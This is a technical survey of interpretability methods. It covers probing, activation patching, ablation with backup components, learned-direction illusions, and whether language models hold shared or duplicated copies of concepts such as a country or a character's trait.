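Whether a language's name appears along the lens directions when no question needs it may depend on training. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that pass their state through the same layers several times. In one such model, Ouro-2.6B, the name was easier to read when the task required it. In a version with further training on reasoning, the name was fully readable whether or not the task required it. The paper presents this finding as tentative because it tested only one condition, but it is another reason not to assume that a model uses the name just because it is present.

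### Counting characters and breaking lines

A second experiment removes the objection about untouched positions. The researchers showed the model passages with lines of roughly equal length. To continue a passage in the same layout, the model has to track how many characters fit on a line. They compared this task with two questions that asked for the number of characters in a line and the first letter of that number written as a word.

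In one passage, the model gave the count as 46 and its first letter as F. The researchers replaced every number in the forties with the matching number in the sixties, this time at every position in the prompt. The count became 65, close to the expected 66, and the letter became S, for "sixty". The same edit did not move the line break when the model was continuing the passage. The pattern held across eleven passages.

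The count was present in only some tasks, while the name of the language was present in all of them. When the model continued the passage, the lens showed almost no number words. They appeared at twenty positions when the model was asked for the count, and at more when it was asked for the first letter, although it never wrote a number in that case.

This changes what the unmoved line breaks can show. A swap does almost nothing where neither concept is present, so covering every position did not mean that the researchers had changed the count the model was using. They showed that breaking lines does not require a count along the lens directions, but not that the model counts twice. It could have a single count outside those directions, which the line-break mechanism reads directly and which the model copies to the lens directions only when a question calls for it:

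- count → line break
- count → copy along the lens directions → reported number or first letter

In that case the original count is a shared variable, and the swap changed a copy that the model uses only to answer the questions. To test this, a researcher would have to patch the original count and see whether the line break and the reported number both change. Similarly, if patching a late site changes the answer about a country's capital but not the one about its language, both answers may still depend on one representation in an earlier layer.

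In a separate commentary on the paper, Nanda suggests why some information might stay outside the shared directions. If only one mechanism produces a concept and only one other reads it, the concept doesn't have to be in a format that the rest of the model can use. A character count used for line breaks could be an example. Nanda's replication on Qwen did not include the language or character-count experiments, so the evidence for both results still comes only from Claude.

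Gurnee and colleagues call tasks "automatic" if their answers stay the same after the swap and "flexible" if their answers change to match it. They acknowledge that they cannot predict which group a new task will fall into, and suggest that a model's automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't depend on the lens directions. Under that definition, calling a task automatic would restate the result of the swap without explaining it.

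### Naming a country and avoiding it

The same direction can also serve different purposes in different layers. In another experiment, sentences implied a concept without naming it, such as one describing a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the country described or a different one. The researchers used 63 sentences on which the model did both reliably, then removed the lens direction for the implied concept in one of two ranges of layers.

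Removing the direction for "France" late, at about 75–92% of the network's depth, made the model less likely to say "France" in either task. Removing it earlier, at about 38–54%, hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. That probability started low, because the researchers had kept only sentences where it was at most 15%. Removing the direction for a different country had a much smaller effect.

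The late removal shows that naming uses the "France" direction. After the early removal ends, later layers may use the rest of the state to write "France" back along that direction in time for the model to name it. Avoiding France apparently requires the direction earlier. The experiment separates the two uses by when they need the information, but it does not show that the model keeps a separate copy for each.

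### One character's trait at another character's tokens

The clearest evidence that a model can use two copies differently comes from *Slot Machines*, in which Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey studied Qwen3-32B. A binding tag only links a name to its attribute, but they looked for the attribute itself in more than one place. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", for example, the states at Bob's tokens might represent that Alice is tall as well as that Bob is cool.

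#### Finding the copies

They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters with four sentences per character. Every description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They recorded a middle layer's state at each full stop and trained a probe on these states to predict the traits of all the characters described so far.

This probe had four classifiers, each with its own direction for each trait, whereas an ordinary probe has only one direction per trait. Another component learned which classifier to use for which character at each point in the text. Accuracy was 29.7% with one classifier, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing. The extra classifiers would have added little if the model had represented traits the same way everywhere. The probe was nearly perfect for the character being described, but these averages also include characters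 from much earlier in the text, whose traits are hard to read.

One classifier specialised in the current character and another in the previous one. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity and prior-entity slots. The classifiers' weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so they read nearly unrelated directions. The pattern of similarities among traits also differed between the slots, with a correlation of 0.34. If the prior-entity slot were just a rotated version of the current-entity slot, the same traits would resemble each other in both.

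#### Testing what each copy does

Bogdan and Lindsey ran four tests of 200 trials each to find out whether the model uses both copies. The prompts described six characters in short sentences: Zed is strong, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, Carol is funny, David is brave and Elaine is organised.

The first test asked who came after Alice. In the donor prompt, Alice and Carol had traded places, so David followed Alice. The researchers copied the states at Bob's and David's sentences from the donor prompt, where the words were the same and only the preceding character differed. The patch shifted the model's preference from Bob towards David, which means that the states at Bob's tokens include information about who came before him and that the model uses it.

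Patching keys had a larger effect than patching values. In attention, a position's key determines how well it matches another position's query, and its value is the information passed along if the two match. The model therefore seems to find the answer by searching for the character whose predecessor was Alice.

In the second test, the model had to say whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. Patching would not work here, because if a donor prompt described Alice as the opposite of cool, the state at Bob's "cool" might already record the conflict, and the patch would copy that too. The researchers instead steered the state at "cool" along the direction for a previous character with the opposite trait. Doing this at the input to the MLP blocks made the model more likely to report a conflict, and steering the other way made it less likely. Steering the keys and values had no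 such effect. MLP blocks process each position separately, so they appear to compare the two traits at Bob's tokens.

The other two tests were factual questions about whether the list included anyone tall and what the tall character's name was. The table compares the effect of changing Alice's information at her own tokens with the effect of changing it at the next character's tokens.

| Question | Change at Alice's tokens | Change at the next character's tokens |
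|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Large effect | Clear effect |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | "Yes" rose whichever way they steered, probably from damage | Conflict reports rose or fell as predicted |
| Is anyone tall? | "Yes" became more likely | Almost no effect |
| What is the tall character called? | Preference moved to the donor's answer | No effect |

The tests of order and name patched two characters at a time so that every name and trait stayed somewhere in the list.

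The first two rows show that the copy at Bob's tokens can affect answers, which makes the lack of effect in the last two informative. It also counts against the idea that this copy is a backup. When the question was whether anyone was tall, the receiving prompt contained no tall character. If either copy were enough to produce a "yes", inserting "tall" into the copy at Bob's tokens should have produced one. The researchers measured logits, so even a modest contribution should have been visible if the answer stayed the same.

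The difference in directions may explain why the copy doesn't affect answers to factual questions. A question that requires finding a current character who is tall would not match a state that represents "the previous character is tall" along a different direction. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly, and they used short lists and one main model.

#### When one token has to hold two facts

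This division of labour causes problems when a sentence attaches two facts to the same word. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.", the word "food" is linked to both Alice and Bob. On 400 questions about such sentences, Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. A model that stored only one fact per object could still score 75% by answering half the questions correctly from that fact and guessing the rest with 50% accuracy.

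Most of the models tested did almost perfectly when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name can hold its own fact. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled the original sentences well. These two models may use the second copy more flexibly or spread the two facts over neighbouring tokens, so the limits found in Qwen3-32B may not apply to stronger models.

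### Unused copies, single-purpose copies and backups

A probe can find a second copy of some information without showing what the copy does. The copy may have no role in the answer, serve a separate purpose, or be able to replace the main copy. The table shows how interventions would distinguish these cases.

| Second copy | Insert new content into it | Remove it alone | Remove it and the main copy |
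|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable but unused | No answers change | No answers change | Same damage as removing the main copy alone |
| Used for one purpose | Only answers for that purpose change | Only those answers suffer | Answers that use either copy suffer |
| True backup | Answers that use the main copy shift | Little or no change | More damage than removing either alone |

As with any ablation, removing only one copy does not show whether that copy is unused or a backup. Barez and colleagues use the term "amnesic probing" for erasing what a probe has found and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

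*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes information that a model seems not to use. The researchers trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets. A probe could estimate the nesting depth at a position with a correlation of 0.67, but removing this information did not reduce accuracy on the harder test strings. Such information may still have a role, since further interventions showed that some directions the model did not need still helped determine where its attention went.

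Probes can also miss copies that matter. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied models that count objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the objects' tokens, but patching those tokens did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching them changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. A researcher who used probes to count a model's copies of France could therefore include copies that don't affect the answer and miss some that do.

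A single probe can also combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used features from a sparse autoencoder to examine a probe that distinguishes truthful from deceptive answers. Many of the features the probe relied on had little influence on whether the model answered "True" or "False", but a smaller group affected both the probe's output and the model's answer.

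By these criteria, the prior-entity slot is a single-purpose copy, because it affects the model's comparisons between neighbouring characters but not its answers to questions about one character. The removal tag that Tang and colleagues found at a box's label is an unused copy, at least when the model lists the box's contents.

The language experiment doesn't show whether the passage acts as a backup for "Spanish" at the question's tokens, because the swap put "French" there, which could have outweighed anything the passage supplied. A better test would be to remove "Spanish" from the question without inserting another language. If the model still named Spanish, that would show that the passage or some other part of the state can supply the answer when the usual copy is missing.

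## Backup components and false positives in patching

If a model still names Spanish after a researcher removes "Spanish" from the question, another copy may have supplied the answer, or later layers may have made up for the loss without holding a copy. Later layers can do this because they compute from the altered state. Patching can also produce a false positive by changing the answer through a part of the model that has no effect in ordinary runs.

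### Heads that take over when others fail

The best-known backup components are in GPT-2 Small. To complete a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", the model has to find the name that occurs only once. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name to avoid. Three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 then attend to the other name and copy it to the end of the sentence.

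*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that when researchers ablated the name movers, backup heads began to copy the name, and other heads that normally suppress it did so less.

Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) set aside GPT-2 Small's three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads by how much damage each caused when ablated alone. A randomly chosen backup, from the eight that earlier work had identified, outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head only 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When the study ablated the name movers first and ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance grew, the figure rose to 94%. This test only works if the researcher already knows the main heads, and a different set of main heads may have different backups.

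McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated a whole attention layer in a model recalling facts, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would be an obvious explanation for backup components.

#### Compensation without a copy

McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP blocks lower the score of the most likely token, which can make it look as if a model has a backup when it has none. Suppose several heads together add 6 logits to "Paris", and a later block subtracts half of the total it receives, leaving a final score of 3. If a researcher ablates a head that supplied 4 of the 6, the block receives 2 and subtracts 1, leaving a final score of 1. Removing the head lowers the final score by only 2 logits, even though the head supplied 4 and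 no other component replaced its contribution.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that this opposition already exists in the intact model, so ablating a head reveals it rather than triggering a repair. In the name task, seven heads responded to the size of the ablation as the paper predicted, and all seven were counterweights of this kind.

Other components can also increase their support after ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared the measured score with a baseline in which no other component responds to the damage. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the gap was 0.97 logits, and increased support from components outside the suppressing heads accounted for 0.51 of it. With twenty or more heads ablated, this support was at least twice as large as the gain from weaker suppression. This does not show that those components duplicate the missing information, because the measure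 counts any component whose contribution rises. The study also found compensation in Pythia-410M when it stored the heads' weights at low precision instead of switching the heads off, so compensation does not require complete removal.

Clamping the later components prevents both kinds of compensation, but the clamped values come from a run with a different upstream state, so clamping can itself introduce a mismatch.

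For a country swap, suppression proportional to the total has little effect on partial effects measured on the 0-to-1 scale. A block that halves every lead halves both the patched effect and the full effect, so their ratio stays the same. Suppression that responds only to certain heads would distort the ratio and any estimate of how much weight each copy carries.

Removal experiments are more vulnerable to this problem. Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest lens directions, and scores on knowledge questions barely changed. Weaker suppression could have hidden some of the damage, but it could not have led the model to answer "Paris" unless something else in the model still identified France or its capital. The preserved answers are therefore still evidence of another source of that information.

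### Removing one unit or removing a direction

Spreading information thinly over many components has a similar effect on ablation studies. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) found an example in GPT-2 on the name task. They used DAS, which learns directions from swaps, to find a direction that tracked which of the two names came first. Swapping this information in the combined output of layer 8's attention heads changed the answer as intended about 48% of the time. Swapping it in any single head never did, and swapping it in the two most important heads together did so less than 20% of the time.

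Two studies of specially built transformers show the contrast more sharply. In Oskin (2026), *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, part of each MLP block consists of units that compute "A and B" or "A but not B" from two values between 0 and 1. One unit in the first layer separated common function words and punctuation from content words. Switching it off changed the model's average loss by less than 0.001 nats, but removing the function-word direction from the whole layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same length. For a direction that tracked sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

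The arithmetic explains the difference. If unit i has activity a_i and writes along the vector w_i, the layer's output is

output = Σ_i a_i w_i

Ablating one unit removes one term. Removing a direction d (of length 1) subtracts

(Σ_i a_i w_i · d) d

which takes away every unit's contribution along d at once. If 180 units contribute equally, ablating one removes about 0.6% of the signal, and removing the direction removes all of it.

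#### Many copies or one distributed code

In the later study of legible transformers, Oskin found the same pattern and tested what caused it. Ablating a single "A and B" unit typically had no measurable effect, while ablating all of them across the network raised the loss by 0.65 nats. Either the model computed a few operations many times over, or it spread each operation across many units that were useless alone.

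To tell these apart, Oskin removed the units' combined contribution in one layer and put back only the part along a limited number of directions. In the first layer, four directions restored 95% of the effect. Each operation had about 180 units, and a single unit's activity could reproduce it with a correlation above 0.9. Near the end of the 12-layer network, a similar recovery took about 256 directions. Each operation there combined 15 to 40 units, and the best single unit had a correlation of only 0.4–0.7.

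A researcher could apply this test to a country. If a few directions restored the answers, many units might be repeating the same code, whereas needing hundreds would suggest a distributed code. Choosing the directions by how much the states vary would be a mistake. In every layer, a single direction accounted for 74–90% of the variation, but in one late layer that direction restored only 3.7% of the effect. Methods such as PCA, which was included in the RAVEL comparison, could therefore select directions that the model hardly uses.

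Both studies used unusual models with 125 million parameters and concepts other than countries. Oskin considers it plausible that ordinary transformers share the structure, but the specific ratios may differ.

Removing a direction also requires finding it, and removes any other information that overlaps with it. Comparing the result with the effect of removing random directions controls for general damage but not for this overlap. The method also can't count copies, because it affects every unit that writes along the direction. A large effect from removing one direction therefore doesn't show that a single unit or site represents a country. The model may also use information about the country even if changing one unit has no effect.

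### How a patch can create a pathway

Makelov and colleagues mainly study patches that change the answer even though the patched component normally plays no part in producing it. A state of two numbers is enough to show how this works.

Suppose the state is (−1, 0) for France and (1, 0) for China. No later part of the model uses the first number, because the model normally gets the country from somewhere else. The second number is always 0 in ordinary runs, but the model would output "Beijing" if it were 1.

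We now patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The amount along v is −1/√2 for France and +1/√2 for China, a difference of √2. Moving the France state by √2 along v adds (1, 1) to it, which gives (0, 1).

| Part of the China state patched into the France run | Resulting state | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | Paris |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | Paris |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | Paris |
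| Amount along the diagonal | (0, 1) | Beijing |

The first number differs between the countries, and the second can affect the output. Patching along the diagonal uses the difference in the first number to change the second, so a difference that normally has no effect on the later layers now affects them. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

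MLP blocks are especially prone to this. In GPT-2 Small, each block computes 3,072 numbers internally, then compresses them to the residual stream's 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the internal state therefore have no effect on the block's output. Information in the residual stream also tends to show up in those dimensions, whether or not the block uses it. Makelov and colleagues expect such a direction in nearly every MLP block that lies between a component writing some information and one reading it. They found one even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

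#### Two controls in the name task

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one inside the layer-8 MLP block and one in the residual stream after it. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the correct name's logit lead over the other name. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit.

| What they patched | Inside the MLP block | Residual stream |
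|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that could not influence the output eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole block slightly helped the correct name. The residual-stream direction passed both checks.

Patching the whole state needs no further training, so this control is easy to run. Removing the disconnected part requires knowing what the later components read. That is easy inside an MLP block, which has a single output. In the residual stream, however, every direction affected some later head, so the researchers had to treat a direction as disconnected if the three name movers did not read it.

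The same problem appeared in factual recall. Patching along a learned direction in an MLP block could make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated the effect, and patching the whole block had a negligible effect. Makelov and colleagues also showed that, in some layers, this kind of intervention closely approximates a standard method of editing facts by changing an MLP block's weights. This would explain why such edits can succeed in layers that do not appear to store the fact.

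#### The reply

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as real features of how networks distribute information. Part of their argument concerns a small network from the original paper, whose three hidden units hold x, 0 and x for an input x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal, but patching along the sum of the first two units' directions still makes the network output the donor's input.

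Wu and colleagues applied the original paper's test to the third unit, which both sides consider genuine. Removing its disconnected part changes the direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). If the receiving input is 1 and the donor input is 5, patching along this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. The direction loses 80% of its effect and so fails the test.

That result depends on leaving the shorter vector at its reduced length. Stretching it back to length 1 restores the full output of 5, but it does the same for the illusory direction, whose remaining part points the same way. Without stretching, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, while the genuine one keeps only 20%. Neither version of the test can therefore distinguish the two directions in this network.

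Besides that test, the evidence from GPT-2 includes patching the whole MLP block, which involves no such decomposition. Wu and colleagues object that the learned MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. They add that a patch could halve a negligible lead and score 50% without changing the model's behaviour. The original paper had already argued in defence of its measure that several components often contribute to one answer, so three that each removed half of the lead would reliably change the answer.

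The reply by Wu and colleagues is stronger on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction only had to produce one known answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others. This guards against a direction that only fits the answer it was trained on, but it needs more data and does not rule out dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues had tested their name-task direction on new names and sentence patterns, and it still failed the other checks.

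The MLP block could also hold two real signals that cancel each other, in which case patching one would expose something the model does compute. Makelov and colleagues admit that they cannot exclude this, but they find it implausible that every MLP block along the way would contain such a pair. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version with Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

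#### False copies of a country

This problem affects claims of duplication more than claims of sharing. Suppose a model stores a single representation of France in the residual stream, and a researcher trains a direction for France in each MLP block between the components that write that representation and those that read it. Most of the blocks could appear to contain a copy, even though the model uses only the shared representation.

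The France-to-China swap is less exposed to this kind of false positive. Each of its directions has the form Jᵀu, where J describes how the later layers respond on average. Such a direction has no component that J maps to zero, so its variation can't come from something the later layers don't respond to, to the extent that J describes them accurately.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

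Patching in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, does not remove every false positive. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied why, in published results, patching a learned direction often changes the answer more than replacing the entire state that contains it. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for finding such directions, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching.

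For small changes to a model's state, the effects of orthogonal parts of the change provably add up to the effect of the whole. If patching the whole state moves the answer 4 logits towards Beijing and patching one direction alone moves it 10, the rest of the state must move it 6 logits back. The direction's larger effect doesn't mean that it has isolated the country more cleanly.

DAS usually learns its direction by minimising cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer rises. Training therefore favours directions whose effects the rest of the state would normally offset. In six small models on a movie-review task, applying this version of DAS to the last state before the output had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of replacing the whole input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the real replacement, its effect was close to that target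 across fourteen models.

Cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at most sites inside the network. These included sites where replacing the whole state had no significant effect, so a map of DAS effects could show the country at sites that do not carry it. Most of the extra effect there came through changes in attention.

In one of their examples, RAVEL's city-to-language task, the learned direction in Llama-3.2-3B had a larger effect than replacing the whole input on all 100 test pairs. A large learned effect is therefore weaker evidence that a small part of the state isolates an entity or attribute. RAVEL's own scores count changed and preserved answers, so an excess effect can go undetected once the desired answer is already ahead. The excess could also make a change of country or language succeed when it would otherwise fail. The preservation scores are still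 informative, because a stronger intervention doesn't by itself explain why the other attributes stay the same.

Comparing each learned effect with a whole-state patch at the same site requires only extra runs. Training a second direction to match the real effect takes more work, but it can show how much of the excess came from the training objective. A whole-state patch can be an unreliable limit, because if a model really does hold two opposing signals, patching everything will hide both.

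### States that no prompt produces

In the two-number example, no ordinary prompt produces the patched state (0, 1). Makelov and colleagues looked for a similarly abnormal state in GPT-2 by measuring how strongly the MLP block's output pushed the name movers towards one name. This push normally depended only weakly on the order of the names, but after the patch it depended strongly on the order, and in the opposite direction.

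For a country swap, a researcher could record the outputs of later components on many real prompts about France and China, then check whether the patched outputs fall within the recorded range. This takes many extra runs, and the result depends on which prompts the researcher chooses. Each value in a patched output can also fall within its range even if the model never produces that combination of values on real prompts.

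Staying within the normal range would also rule out the test that puts different countries in different copies, because no ordinary prompt produces that mixture. If the model gives none of the predicted answers, the copies may not exist, or the later layers may be unable to process the mixture.

### Answers favoured by a related word

Even a state within the normal range can change an answer through association. Oskin compared two ways of inserting France into a middle layer. One added the word's vector from the model's vocabulary, and the other added the average difference between states in texts that mention France and states in matched texts that don't. The target was the model's next-word probabilities when a real mention of France comes before the text.

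Oskin measured the KL divergence from this target, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.77 with no edit and 0.45 with the average difference. Inserting the vocabulary vector late in the network gave divergences of 13–30 for the concepts tested, because it mainly raised the score of the inserted word itself. The average difference also raised the scores of "Paris" and "French".

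Comparing the full set of output probabilities after an edit with those from a prompt that actually mentions the entity reveals when the edit only makes one word more likely. Each test needs a matching prompt, and the comparison can't show that the model has looked up a capital, because an ordinary mention of France also makes "Paris" more likely. Distinguishing lookup from association requires questions where the associated answer is wrong, such as the capital of Australia, which is Canberra rather than Sydney. Such questions are scarce, and the model has to know the correct answers.

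Overlapping directions can cause the same confusion. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) shows that changing one feature also changes the influence of any feature whose direction is similar. If the directions for "China" and "Chinese" have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding four units of "China" raises the amount measured along "Chinese" by two. The paper's upper limit on the resulting output error grows with the squares of the edit's size and the overlaps.

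To reduce the overlap, Miller and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on similar directions, inserted it into Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around it. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" in a problem about writing letters. The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still calculated the correct total of 624 pages. Accuracy on a set of school maths problems did not fall as the penalty increased. But these results apply to the fine-tuned model, and the features may still be entangled in the original.

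Overlap could make a capital answer and a language answer change together even if each readout used its own stored attribute. A researcher can test for this by removing the parts of the edit that lie along the "Beijing" and "Chinese" directions and repeating the swap. If both answers still change, overlap with those directions does not explain the result. If they stop changing, the result is ambiguous, because the removed parts may also have belonged to the model's representation of China.
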